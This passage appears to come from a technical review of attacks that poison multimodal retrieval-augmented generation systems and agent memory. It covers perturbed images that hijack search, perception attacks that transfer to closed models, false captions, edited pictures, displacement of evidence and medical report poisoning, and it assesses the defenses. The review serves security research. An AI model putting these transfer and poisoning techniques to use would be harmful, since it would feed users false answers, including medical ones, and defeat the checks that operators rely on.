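The captions also provide an indirect measure of whether a perturbation affects a second model. When the same model handled both retrieval and captioning, and the attack did not try to preserve captions, only 1.8% of captions stayed identical with BLIP and 0.4% with CoCa. In the main experiments, where the captioning model, Qwen2-VL, was different from the embedding model, 67.5% of captions stayed identical without the caption term in the attack and 89.8% with it. Perturbations strong enough to take over a search thus often left another model's caption unchanged. The comparison is rough because the captioning models differ and because, for at least some of the BLIP and CoCa images, the team switched off the penalty on visible changes, which may have allowed larger perturbations.

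To find out why retrieval and captioning respond so differently, the team used BLIP for both tasks and measured the effect of blurring one small square of an image at a time, at 169 positions in each of 1,000 images. The two tasks shared 30.9% of their most sensitive fifth of positions, compared with 20.1% expected by chance. Retrieval tended to depend on details connected to the question, and captioning on the scene as a whole. The blurred images were the users' query photographs, so the test is weaker evidence about the planted images. It does suggest why an image can have an accurate caption and still be retrieved for the wrong query. Checking captions against images would therefore not expose this attack.

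### Several wordings of one question

A system can also search several times with different wordings and merge the lists. Ju and colleagues tested a version that uses the original question and three paraphrases, always with the same query photograph. Each wording produces its own ranking, and the top ten records from each contribute to a combined score, known as reciprocal rank fusion:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d)

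The sum covers the rankings in which record d appears. This formula rewards consistency far more than a high rank. If a planted record comes first for three wordings and misses the top ten for the fourth, it scores 3/61, or 0.049. A clean record that comes tenth for all four wordings scores 4/70, or 0.057, and ranks above it.

The merged search lowered the attack's average success from 77.6% to 60.1%. Nearly all of this reduction occurred under UniIR and SigLIP. Under CLIP, success fell by only about four points, and the accuracy of answers under attack was about 14.5% with or without the extra wordings. The limited effect makes sense, because paraphrasing changes only half of each query vector, while the half from the photograph stays the same. The planted images had also already proved fairly robust to rewording.

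### The same pictures in another collection

The caption weight had its largest effect when Ju and colleagues reused the perturbed pictures on WebQA's text-only queries. The table shows the share of WebQA queries for which at least one planted picture reached the top three.

| Weight on the stored image | UniIR | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7% | 85.3% | 98.5% |
| 75% | 62.9% | 40.9% | 80.9% |
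| 50% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 27.3% |

The values in the top row are surprisingly high for pictures unrelated to the questions. A plausible explanation is the gap between text and image vectors. The attacker had pulled each picture's vector towards a query vector that was half text, which probably moved it closer to text-only questions than ordinary photographs are. Pictures optimized for single queries would then behave much like universal ones.

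The same account explains the steep fall further down. Once the stored vectors include captions, every clean record also lies partly among the text vectors, so the planted pictures lose their special position. The rate of changed answers fell even faster, from 48.6–68.5% with images alone to 1.6–13.6% with images and captions weighted equally.

The number of planted pictures may explain some of the high rates. The attack on InfoSeek, the original dataset, used three pictures for each of 1,000 queries. If the team moved all 3,000 pictures to WebQA, any of them could count as a hit for any question, and that is far more pictures than most attackers could add to a collection.

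## Perturbations meant to control a generator the attacker cannot inspect

A planted image that reaches the generator must still change the answer. A perturbation can do this by making the generator write a specified reply or recognize something that a person would not see in the image. In the tests by Shereen and colleagues, forced replies never transferred to a generator that was not used to optimize the perturbation. Altered recognition transfers much better, and by 2026 the strongest attack of this kind succeeded in more than half of trials on every closed generator it was tried on. However, those trials gave the image directly to the generator and asked for a description, which is easier for the attacker than changing an answer in a system that retrieves several items.

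### Forced output and altered perception

A forced-output attack raises the probability of a reply that the attacker has chosen. Generators write one token at a time, so the log-probability of the reply y is a sum over its tokens:

log P(y | q, I′) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | q, I′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the query and I′ is the perturbed image. Every term depends on one generator's weights and vocabulary. Two generators can recognize the same objects in a picture and still assign very different probabilities to the next word.

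Partial transfer is also hard to see in the output. In an invented example, the target reply has six tokens. On the generator used for the optimization, the perturbation raises each token's probability to 0.99, so the whole reply has a probability of 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. On a second generator, the same perturbation raises the first token's probability tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, but the generator still begins with a different token 99% of the time, which makes the rest of the target reply unlikely.

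A perception attack ignores the generator's words. It targets the visual encoder, the part of a generator that turns pixels into features for the language model. The attacker picks a target picture, I*, and raises the average similarity between its features and those of the perturbed image over m surrogate encoders:

(1/m) Σᵢ cos(fᵢ(I′), fᵢ(I*))

If I′ is a photograph of a bicycle and I* shows a dog, the attack succeeds if the generator describes a dog. Such an attack is more likely to transfer, because any model that describes photographs well has to pick out the main objects, whatever its training data.

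According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same CLIP encoder, while BLIP-2, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each use a different one. If a perturbation optimized on that CLIP encoder works on LLaVA, it has therefore not transferred to an unfamiliar encoder. Outsiders usually cannot tell how closely a closed generator's encoder resembles the surrogates.

In exchange, the attacker gives up control of the wording. Perturbing a picture of a bicycle so that the generator identifies it as a dog can spoil the answer to a question about what the picture shows, but it cannot supply a false founding date for a company unless the target picture contains a readable date and the generator reads that date from the perturbed image.

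### Forced replies on a second generator

In an earlier version of their paper, Shereen and colleagues optimized pages on one of two small open generators, SmolVLM and Qwen2.5-VL, then used forced retrieval to test them on the other. They made six universal pages, one for each pairing of three embedding models with the two generators, and optimized each to make the generator reply with a stock refusal. Five pages made the generator they were optimized on repeat the refusal word for word on every test query. The sixth, optimized jointly on ColPali and SmolVLM, did so for only 5% of queries.

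On the other generator, the answers' similarity to the refusal was between −0.033 and −0.001, so the perturbation had no measurable effect in the intended direction. The answers may still have been wrong, because the page was the only evidence supplied and was irrelevant to the queries. The transfer scores do not compare the answers with the correct ones.

Pages aimed at one query scored higher on the other generator, from 0.37 to 0.60 with an average of 0.49, but their target was a plausible wrong answer, which an ordinary answer resembles even when the attack fails. In the full-access tests, answers to other questions from the same collection scored 0.20 to 0.25 against the attacker's text. Being about the same field therefore explains part of the 0.49, and answering the same question probably explains most of the rest. Measuring the attack's own effect would require the score of an unperturbed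 page on the same question, which is missing.

The scores are also noisy. One page scored 0.40, 0.53 and 0.54 on Qwen2.5-VL in the three tests that differed only in the embedding model, which should not affect the score when retrieval is forced.

A universal page optimized jointly on CLIP-L, GME, SmolVLM and Qwen2.5-VL produced the exact refusal for 95% to 100% of queries on SmolVLM and 100% on Qwen2.5-VL. Adding ColPali to the optimization lowered the SmolVLM rate to between 55% and 60%, so optimizing the same image for another embedding model can weaken control of a generator. One image can therefore control two generators when it is optimized on the token probabilities of both, but the team did not test these pages on a third generator.

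### A baseline that never reached the generator

Liu and colleagues compared their attack with a visual prompt-injection baseline, which perturbs a generated picture until its features resemble those of a written instruction to give the attacker's answer. The baseline's success rate was zero on both of their datasets with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator.

That zero is almost no evidence about Claude, because the system never retrieved the images on either dataset. Accuracy stayed at 96% and 82%, the same as without an attack. Even without a perturbation, the system retrieved the same generated pictures and texts at rates of only 1% and 3%. Moving a picture's features towards an instruction does not make the search more likely to select it for a question about a building or a car. Testing whether the hidden instruction worked would have required forcing the system to retrieve the images.

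A separate reason to doubt that it would have is that the baseline matches an image to text, and earlier work on perception attacks had found that matching an image to another image transfers better. Liu and colleagues judged image-based control of closed generators too costly or too weak, and put the false claim in the attached text instead.

### Perturbed photographs on closed generators

The case for image-based control became much stronger in 2025, when *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues) introduced M-Attack, a perception attack that uses three CLIP models as surrogates. Earlier methods mostly compared whole images, but M-Attack compares a different random part of the perturbed image with the target picture at each step. This pushes recognizable details of the target into many regions of the perturbed image.

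The team perturbed 100 photographs, changing each pixel by at most about 6% of the brightness range. It asked each closed model to describe the perturbed photograph and the target picture, and a language model rated how similar the two descriptions were. A score above 0.3 counted as success. The success rate was 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% on o1, 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AttackVLM, an older method that uses a single surrogate, never exceeded 2% on the three models used for comparison.

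The reasoning models did no better than their ordinary counterparts, probably because reasoning takes place in text after the encoder has processed the image. Smaller perturbations were much less effective. At about 3% of the brightness range, the success rate was 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5.

Li and colleagues also found that comparing whole images brought the perturbed photograph closest to its target under the surrogates but gave the lowest success on the closed models. This resembles the finding from image classifiers that a larger effect on the surrogate need not improve transfer.

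A threshold of 0.3 accepts fairly loose matches. The team also listed several keywords for each target picture and counted how many appeared in the description. On GPT-4o, at least a quarter of the keywords appeared in 82% of cases, but all of them in only 13%. The 13% figure may matter more for question answering, where the answer often depends on one specific detail.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares a new attack, IAU-FOA, with older ones on newer models, using 1,000 pairs of photographs. Its test is stricter than in earlier work, counting an attack as successful only if the similarity is at least 0.5. IAU-FOA extends the team's 2025 FOA-Attack, which matches groups of image patches as well as whole images. The new version matches a group less strictly if the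 target has no good counterpart for it, and varies brightness and colour during the optimization.

| Attack | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average of six closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| M-Attack | 30.9% | 28.5% | 53.5% | 34.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 34.0% | 35.0% | 58.1% | 39.7% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 52.5% | 45.4% | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| MPCAttack | 67.3% | 45.3% | 72.4% | 58.9% |
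| IAU-FOA | 77.6% | 69.6% | 82.2% | 75.0% |

All six attacks in the table used the same five surrogates and the same limit on pixel changes, so the differences in their results come from the methods. Claude models were the hardest targets in the 2025 tests, but here Claude Opus 4.8 was the easiest of the six targets for M-Attack and all its successors.

The team chose its settings by testing them on the same six closed models, which may have made the results somewhat optimistic. Those tuning tests used 100 pairs, on which IAU-FOA averaged 85.5%, ten points higher than on the full set. In August 2026, the team ran a fairer test on five newer models. IAU-FOA's success rate was 55.7% to 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. MPCAttack, the best earlier method on average, reached 25.0% to 31.5% on the GPT-5.6 models. Newer models can therefore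 make an existing attack less effective, but a better attack recovered much of the loss.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even when the method and model have the same names. Li and colleagues reported 42% for AnyAttack on GPT-4o. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reported 0.1% at a threshold of 0.8, with an average similarity of 0.044. The threshold cannot explain the whole gap because, if scores cannot be negative, an average of 0.044 means that at most 15% of the images scored 0.3 or more. The rest must come from differences in the images, the way the teams ran the attack, the scoring or the version of GPT-4o.

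The photographs also come from few sources. Li's team and Jia's team both perturbed images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which uses 1,000 pairs and 15 target models, also perturbed images from that competition. Like Jia's team, it took its target images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Success on such photographs does not show that a perturbation can make a generator misread a figure in a scanned report.

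### How much an ensemble of visual encoders helps

Ensembles have helped much more here than in the tests of planted pages under a held-out embedding model. Li and colleagues report that removing the ensemble reduced M-Attack's performance by 40%. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tests an attack on agents that have to respect price limits. Two surrogates gave success rates of 13% and 16% on GPT-4o when used separately, and 41% when used together. Adding a third raised the rate to 43%, and a fourth raised it to 45%. The paper rounds these values and calls them descriptive, so the large jump from one surrogate to two is more reliable than the small gains after it.

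Part of the contrast is probably because a description only has to match the target's main subject moderately well, while a planted page has to outscore nearly every other item in a collection.

Success still depends on the encoder. In a preliminary test, the same attack on price limits succeeded in 82% of cases on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The perturbation evidently relied in part on features specific to CLIP, which may be why newer attacks use more varied ensembles. M-Attack and FOA-Attack originally used three CLIP models, and MPCAttack added DINOv2, which was trained on images without text, and a small version of InternVL3.

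Other techniques can improve transfer too, perhaps more than adding surrogates does. In tests of IAU-FOA on 100 pairs, removing the variation in brightness and colour lowered average success from 85.5% to 67.5%, and removing the matching of patches lowered it to 69.2%. Giving all five surrogates equal weight, instead of adjusting the weights during optimization, lowered it only to 80.0%.

Encoders trained to resist perturbations may be harder targets. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested open models with such encoders on images optimized against five vision models, and reports that the encoders were an effective defence. But those attacks were untargeted, so the images only had to make a model misname the object shown.

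### When the image is one of several retrieved items

A forced-output attack can fail because the generator receives more images than the attacker expected. Shereen and colleagues optimized a universal page on CLIP-L and SmolVLM to work as the only retrieved item. Alone, it produced the exact target refusal for 95% of queries. When the generator received five images, the rate fell to zero, even though the attacker had full access to both models. The other four pages changed the generator's input, which affects every token probability.

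An attacker can prepare for this by optimizing the page alongside other pages from the collection. A page optimized with four others produced the refusal for 95% of queries on its own and for 100% in a group of five. The attacker did not need to know which pages the system would retrieve, only a sample of the collection, set at 10% in these tests. However, the tests used the same generator for optimization and evaluation, and no published result shows whether the forced reply also survives a change of generator.

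Perception attacks should be less sensitive to the other images. In many generators, the encoder processes each image separately, so adding images does not change the features of the perturbed one. But the added images do give the language model more evidence to use when answering the question. If a caption or another image already contains the answer, the model can describe the planted image wrongly and still answer correctly.

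Storage may weaken the perturbation before the generator receives the image. On 100 pairs, JPEG compression lowered the average success of IAU-FOA from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%. Compression during ordinary uploading therefore offers little protection, though median-filtering every image would stop some attacks.

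### Unseen embedding models and closed generators together

None of the direct-input studies includes a search. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) tests a perception attack on systems that do search, and whose embedding models and closed generators were not used to optimize the attack. It targets an AI agent's long-term memory, which stores past conversation turns as text, sometimes with an image. The agent searches this memory for evidence, much as other systems search a knowledge base.

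The LUCID attack builds on FOA-Attack and uses three CLIP models as surrogates. It perturbs an image that the user shares, moving it towards a target picture chosen to contradict the right answer. Four of the five memory systems searched with GME by default, and the fifth stored written facts extracted from the images. The attack either replaces the image in an existing conversation or changes an image in a new turn on a new topic. With GPT-4o as the generator, the reported success rates averaged 61.6% for replaced images and 58.4% for new ones.

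For replaced images on one memory system, the attack's success rate was 89.2% against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 85.7% against GPT-4.1, but only 6.0% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The system retrieved the perturbed image for 80.8% of Claude's questions, so retrieval evidently did not guarantee that Claude would accept the false content.

The contrast is smaller when measured by right answers lost, with reported losses of 16.7% for GPT-4o and 13.3% for Claude. For many questions, the conversation's text still contained the right answer, so GPT-4o could reflect the false picture and still give that answer. Claude's answers also became worse overall, even though they seldom matched the target. The success measure is doubtful because it exactly equals the retrieval rate for several generators, and the paper gives both 79.3% and 89.2% for GPT-4o on the same memory system.

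For new images, the rates on that system were 81.3% for GPT-4.1, 62.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 56.3% for both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 48.8% for GPT-4o mini. Most of these figures are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 questions per generator. The rate for GPT-4.1 would then represent 13 questions, and the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 nine. In two of the four kinds of question, the attacker's answer was "yes", which a generator might give for reasons unrelated to the attack.

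Whether the perturbation helped the images get retrieved is much less clear. The stored record includes the user's message, which could match the later question by itself. In the food examples, both the message and the question mention the user's allergies. Blurring the images as a defence cut the attack's average success rate with GPT-4o mini from 35.9% to 15.6%, but the average retrieval rate across the four systems was 92% before the blur and 94% after it. The perturbation therefore seems to have changed the answers, while retrieval seems to have depended mostly on the text.

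Bouzidi and colleagues instead conclude that perturbations made on CLIP transfer to other families of embedding model, citing a retrieval rate that stayed at 80% or more when the search used GME. With SigLIP, the rate was only 15% to 45% on two of the three systems tested. Neither result separates the effect of the pixels from that of the text.

The study's threat model allows the attacker to change only pixels, but its appendix describes replacing the stored caption of an existing image with one that names the wrong answer. If the tests of perturbed images used those captions, part of the success on replaced images came from the false captions.

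The study mainly compares the perturbed image with the unperturbed target picture, planted openly. For replaced images, the unperturbed picture succeeded in 67.9% of cases on average, only about six points more than the perturbed version. This comparison is useful for measuring how well the disguise works, but it does not measure how much the perturbation contributed to retrieval. That would require the retrieval rate for the same conversation turn with its original image. The study ran this case as its clean baseline for replaced images but did not report how often the systems retrieved the turn. For new images, the clean baseline omits the added turn.

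## Readable false content and displaced evidence

An attacker who cannot inspect the generator can still change its answers without hidden pixel patterns, by writing a false claim in the text attached to an image, showing a false fact in the picture itself, or filling the search results with irrelevant items so that the right evidence never reaches the generator. In the main tests by Liu and colleagues, false text produced the attacker's answer for 78% to 100% of queries. In the main tests of *Hidden in the Metadata*, which used a looser measure, it did so for 24% to 92%. Edited pictures produced the attacker's answer for 40% to 65% of queries. Irrelevant items made 77.6% of eligible answers wrong, but the attacker could not choose the wrong answers. None of these attacks uses the generator's gradients, but their demands on the search step differ greatly.

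### A false claim in the attached text

Liu and colleagues build each planted record from one part that gets it retrieved and another that misleads the generator. The misleading part is a short description that supports the attacker's false answer. GPT-4o writes the description, and the attacker checks that GPT-4o gives the false answer after reading it. Most descriptions pass on the first attempt. GPT-4o is a surrogate for the target generator, but the attack does not need the two models to be very similar, because any competent model can read plain English.

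The attack has two variants, which use different pictures. In the "clean-label" variant, an image generator draws a picture that matches the false description, and the attacker, who has full access to the system's embedding model, perturbs it. In the "dirty-label" variant, the attacker copies the user's own query image and needs no access to any part of the system. For example, the attacker might pair a photograph of the White House with a text about Buckingham Palace.

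The team planted five records for each of 50 queries per dataset, and the system fetched three records per query. The ranges below cover eight generators from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Dataset | Correct answers before the attack | Attacker's answer, matching picture | Attacker's answer, copied query image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 86–100% | 86–94% | 96–100% |
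| OVEN | 66–88% | 78–92% | 92–96% |

Each query accounts for two percentage points, so the generators' results differ by only a few queries. The setup also favoured the attacker, because with five planted records and three retrieval places, the generator seldom received any clean evidence.

The duplicate-removal test described earlier better shows the effect of a single planted record, because it left the generator with one false record and two clean ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave the attacker's answer for 54% of InfoSeek queries, down from 98%, and for 78% of OVEN queries, down from 96%.

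### What gets the text retrieved

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the planted records to measure what each contributes. The table gives their InfoSeek results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every record includes the false description.

| Picture | Query text copied into the record | Planted share of fetched records | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | No | 1% | 2% |
| Generated | Yes | 31% | 28% |
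| Generated and perturbed | No | 42% | 32% |
| Generated and perturbed | Yes | 97% | 94% |
| Copied query image | No | 75% | 76% |
| Copied query image | Yes | 100% | 98% |

When the search retrieved the text, the generator usually answered in line with it, so nearly all the variation comes from retrieval. The matching picture is much less useful to an attacker who does not know the embedding model. If the perturbation did not transfer at all, the success rate would fall from 94% to about 28%.

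The copied query image does not have this problem. Its planted records made up 98% to 100% of the fetched records under three embedding models, and the attacker's answer appeared for 96% to 98% of queries, even though the attacker had optimized nothing on those models. But the attacker must have the exact photograph that the user will submit, which is plausible for a widely shared product picture but not for a photograph the user has just taken. Rewording the questions in one test barely affected this variant, but the team never replaced the query photograph with another view of the same subject.

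False text attached to a genuine, unchanged image can also be retrieved when the attacker doesn't know the embedding model. *Hidden in the Metadata* proposes an attack in which a language model writes several false captions for a stored image. The attacker discards captions that no longer fit the image and keeps the remaining one closest to the target question. The study added one false caption per question and searched with four embedding models, fetching one record for MMQA and two for WebQA.

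| Embedding model | MMQA, correct record found before the attack | MMQA, false caption retrieved | WebQA, correct record found before the attack | WebQA, false caption retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 66.1% | 89.1% |
| FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 68.4% | 89.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 78.5% | 94.1% |
| SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 15.7% | 11.4% |

CLIP, FLAVA and OpenCLIP gave similar results on each dataset, which would be expected if all three embed ordinary sentences similarly. SigLIP found the correct record for only about 15% of questions even before the attack, so its extreme values are weak evidence of how an effective search system would respond.

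On WebQA, the generator often followed the false caption even when it also received correct evidence. With CLIP and LLaVA, the correct record still reached the generator for 52.8% of questions, compared with 66.1% before the attack, but accuracy fell from 38.3% to 7.9%. The drop in accuracy is a more reliable measure than the study's own success rate, which counts any answer that appears in the false caption. With CLIP and BLIP-2 on MMQA, that rate was 50.0%, although the system retrieved the false caption for only 40.4% of questions, so some of the successes must be coincidences. The study tested only BLIP-2 and LLaVA, two open generators that are much older than the closed models people now use.

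### Subtle errors and newer closed generators

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested false text on GPT-5 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their system takes a query that includes a medical image, finds the most similar stored image, and gives that stored image and its written report to the generator.

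The M3Att attack does not require the attacker to know the queries. Chest X-rays resemble one another, so their vectors form dense clusters. The attacker groups a sample of similar images into 40 clusters and perturbs one image for each, moving its vector towards the cluster's centre, where it is likely to be close to many future queries. The 40 planted records make up less than 1% of the knowledge base.

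A language model then rewrites the attached reports with small errors, such as describing a normal heart as mildly enlarged. Yang and colleagues argue that modern generators recognize and correct blatant medical errors but accept errors on points where doctors could disagree. Their experiments include no blatantly false reports, so this argument remains untested. Restoring the original reports while keeping the perturbed images recovered much of the lost accuracy, which shows that the false text caused that part of the loss.

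In the paper's "black-box" retrieval attack, the attacker makes small random changes to the image, observes how each one affects its similarity score, and estimates the gradient from the differences. This requires many scores from the deployed embedding model or an exact copy of it, so the results don't show transfer to a different model. The paper's threat model rules out access to the retriever's outputs, so it is unclear where an attacker would get these scores.

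The team reports that this method performed nearly as well as full access on CLIP, BGE-VL and SigLIP. In a separate table for CLIP and one chest X-ray collection, a planted record ranked first for 32.6% of queries and in the top five for 75.9%. The table does not show which kind of access produced these rates. Either way, they do not measure how an image optimized on one embedding model ranks under another.

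The answer tests are more informative about closed generators. The table below gives scores on yes-or-no questions about X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large hospital collection. On this scale, 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, so a score of 50 means 75% of the answers were correct.

| Generator | Without retrieval | With clean retrieval | When the system retrieved a planted record |
|---|---|---|---|
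| GPT-5 Chat | 61.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.7 | 40.6 | 21.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 0.0 |

The planted record removed the benefit of retrieval for all three generators, and GPT-5 Chat scored lower than it did without retrieval. The last column covers only the queries for which the attack's search step succeeded, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others. GPT-5 Chat's score fell less on a second X-ray collection, from 93.9 with clean retrieval to 87.4 with a planted record.

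M3Att reduced performance by 8.78% on average across all models and tasks, including queries for which no planted record ranked first. Liu and colleagues measured a much larger effect, but their attack prepares five records for a known query, while M3Att spreads 40 records over queries not known in advance. The studies also use different measures, since M3Att's scores reflect lost accuracy rather than how often a generator repeated the false diagnosis.

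### A false fact in the picture

False text fails when the system discards it and writes its own captions, as the 2.3% success rate reported earlier for adapted text-based attacks suggests. The attacker can instead put the false fact in the picture. For example, Liang and colleagues planted an edited copy of Rembrandt's self-portrait as Saint Paul in which he holds a sword instead of a book. The target question is what he is holding.

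A vision-language model plans each edit, an image-editing model carries it out, and a vision-language model checks that the result supports the wrong answer. The team ran open models on a single consumer graphics card, without using any part of the target system. With one attempt per question, they produced a usable image for 4,416 of 6,046 questions, or 73%.

The edit must have little effect on the search but determine the generator's answer. Captioning helps because a model that isn't given the question tends to describe the whole scene and skip small details. The question later directs the generator to the altered detail. In a sample of 180 pairs, most edited images stayed close to their originals in the search space, with a cosine distance below 0.2 for 98.9% of image vectors and 88.3% of caption vectors.

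The team tested 1,260 edited pictures in knowledge bases of 30,000 photographs, from which the system fetched one picture per question. One pipeline searched captions written by one of nine models. The other compared questions directly with images, using one of three embedding models. The table shows the share of questions for which the edited picture ranked first.

| Search method | COCO photographs | Flickr30k photographs |
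|---|---|---|
| Captions, range over nine caption writers | 57.2–79.8% | 67.0–88.0% |
| Images, CLIP | 66.75% | 70.87% |
| Images, SigLIP | 76.75% | 75.24% |
| Images, Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 84.05% | 87.70% |

The same pictures served every row. Their rank came from showing the right subject, not from a perturbation.

End-to-end success ranged from 40.16% to 65.40% across all combinations of search method, photo collection and generator. It hardly differed among the six generators, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the caption pipeline on COCO, each generator's lowest success rate was between 40% and 43%, and changing the caption writer could raise it by about 15 points. The search step therefore affected success more than the choice of generator did.

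The attack's success also depended on the type of edit. When the generator received the planted picture directly, it gave the attacker's answer 86.9% of the time for colour changes, 83.0% for replaced objects, 58.0% for changes to the number of objects and 53.9% for changes to their position. Generators may be less accurate at counting and locating objects, which would also make them more likely to miss the false fact.

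The end-to-end rates are optimistic because they exclude the 27% of questions for which the first attempt produced no usable picture. Those failures matter to an attacker who needs a particular false answer, though not to one who can choose among targets. Counting them as failed attacks would lower the range to roughly 29% to 48%.

The test collection also apparently lacked the original of the planted picture. The background photographs came from unrelated datasets, whereas an encyclopedia that covers the Rembrandt portrait would probably contain the genuine image. The two pictures would have almost identical vectors, so either could rank first. If the system retrieved both, the generator would receive one picture showing a book and another showing a sword. The team's test with three retrieved images added other photographs from the collection, so it does not show how generators handle that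 conflict.

### Pages drawn by GPT-4o

Editing works for facts that a photograph can show. A document page can state almost any fact in words, and an image generator can produce such a page. In an earlier version of their paper, Shereen and colleagues used pages generated by GPT-4o as a baseline for their perturbed pages. The table gives the share of target queries for which the generated page ranked first among 1,000 clean pages.

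| Queries that one page has to serve | CLIP-L | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two, each with its own false answer | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Five related | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The readable universal page also did not reach the top five under any model. A readable page ranks well because of its subject, and no subject is relevant to every question. The perturbed universal page avoided this limitation only on CLIP-L.

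For the single query, the answers' similarity to the attacker's text was between 0.79 and 1.00, compared with about 0.46 for failed attacks with a similar target. The drawn page therefore worked on two generators and three embedding models, although the attacker had no access to any of them. This result covers only one query, and the results for two and five queries rest on equally little evidence. In the tests described earlier, pages drawn by Gemini 2.5 Flash also reached the top five under all three embedding models, so the finding does not depend on GPT-4o.

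With five related queries, the drawn page ranked first for only one or two of them, and the answers did not resemble the attacker's text.

### Irrelevant items in place of evidence

Ju and colleagues insert irrelevant pictures that cause harm by displacing useful records, even though the pictures contain no false claims. With clean evidence, the generator correctly answered a question about a plant, but after the attack it replied "Unknown". On another question, it answered the USA after the attack when the correct answer was Brazil.

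With three planted pictures per query, the attack succeeded in an average of 77.6% of eligible cases across three embedding models, four open generators and two scoring methods. A query was eligible if the generator answered it correctly only with clean retrieval. Between 35 and 262 of 1,000 queries were eligible, depending on the models and scoring. Pooling all eligible cases gives a success rate of 79%, so the small groups did not inflate the average.

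Every eligible query is one the generator got wrong without retrieval, so a high rate is likely once the attacker controls the search results. If the planted pictures take all three places, the generator is almost back to answering without retrieval. Averaged over all the combinations, accuracy was 17.4% without retrieval, 30.4% with clean retrieval and 17.2% under attack, which fits this account. The attack cancelled the benefit of the knowledge base but did not push accuracy noticeably below what the generators could achieve alone.

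This is also why the number of planted items matters so much. If only one of the three retrieved pictures is planted, there is room for two useful records, and one useful record may be enough for a correct answer. When the system searched images only, with SigLIP as the embedding model, the poison hit rate (the share of queries for which at least one planted picture reached the top three) was 100% however many pictures the attacker planted. But the attack's success rate was 22.8% with one planted picture and 95.2% with three.

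If the system fetches only one record, a single planted picture is enough for the attack to work. Under UniIR, it made 98.0% of eligible answers wrong by one scoring method and 80.5% by the other. When the system fetched five records, planting five pictures made the attack much stronger.

False text can succeed with fewer items, as in the duplicate-removal test, because it competes with the clean evidence instead of replacing it. Irrelevant pictures don't steer the generator toward a particular wrong answer, so adding more of them makes an error more likely but never lets the attacker choose which one.

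### What must transfer in each case

An attacker who knows neither the embedding model nor the generator needs the planted items to work on both. The attacks differ in how they meet these two requirements.

| Payload | What must hold under an unknown embedding model | What must hold for an unknown generator | Can the attacker choose the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False attached text | The text, or a copied query image, matches the query | It receives the text and believes it | Yes |
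| False fact in the picture | The picture's subject matches the query | It notices the altered detail and believes it | Yes |
| Irrelevant pictures | The perturbation still raises their rank | It cannot answer without the missing evidence | No |

Displacement does not require the generator to extract or use any false content, so switching generators should matter little. But the pictures are unrelated to the query, so their rank depends entirely on the perturbation. Under a different embedding model, the perturbed pictures reached the top three for only 3% of queries. The 77.6% figure therefore applies to an attacker who has the deployed embedding model.

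False text and edited pictures rely on meaning, which different models represent similarly enough for these attacks to transfer. Their success does not show that perturbations transfer better than the earlier tests suggest. Liu and colleagues combine false text with perturbed matching pictures. The text should work on almost any generator, but the pictures' retrieval rank depends on access to the embedding model.

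An attacker might try to combine the advantages by crowding out evidence with many pictures that are on topic but lack the answer. Such pictures would need no perturbation to rank well. Leaving out the answer can be difficult, however, because a genuine picture of the right subject often helps the generator identify that subject. None of the five studies of planted images tested this approach directly.

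### Advance knowledge, detection and the generator's memory

Most of the high success rates depend on knowing the question in advance. Liu and colleagues prepared five records for each query, and Liang and colleagues prepared one picture for each. A picture usually stays relevant when the question is reworded, but a question about a different detail needs a new edit. Attacks that cover many queries are less effective. When Ju and colleagues used 75 pictures for 740 queries in 25 categories, average success fell to 51.6%, and M3Att had broader coverage but a much smaller average effect.

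Anyone who knows the truth can also detect readable falsehoods. A moderator would probably notice a photograph of the White House with a text about Buckingham Palace, which is why the matching-picture variant exists. Subtler errors are harder to find. Yang and colleagues asked two doctoral candidates in medicine to pick out altered reports from a set of 200. When 20 were altered, the candidates' average F1 score was only 0.49, where 1 is a perfect selection and each miss or false alarm lowers the score.

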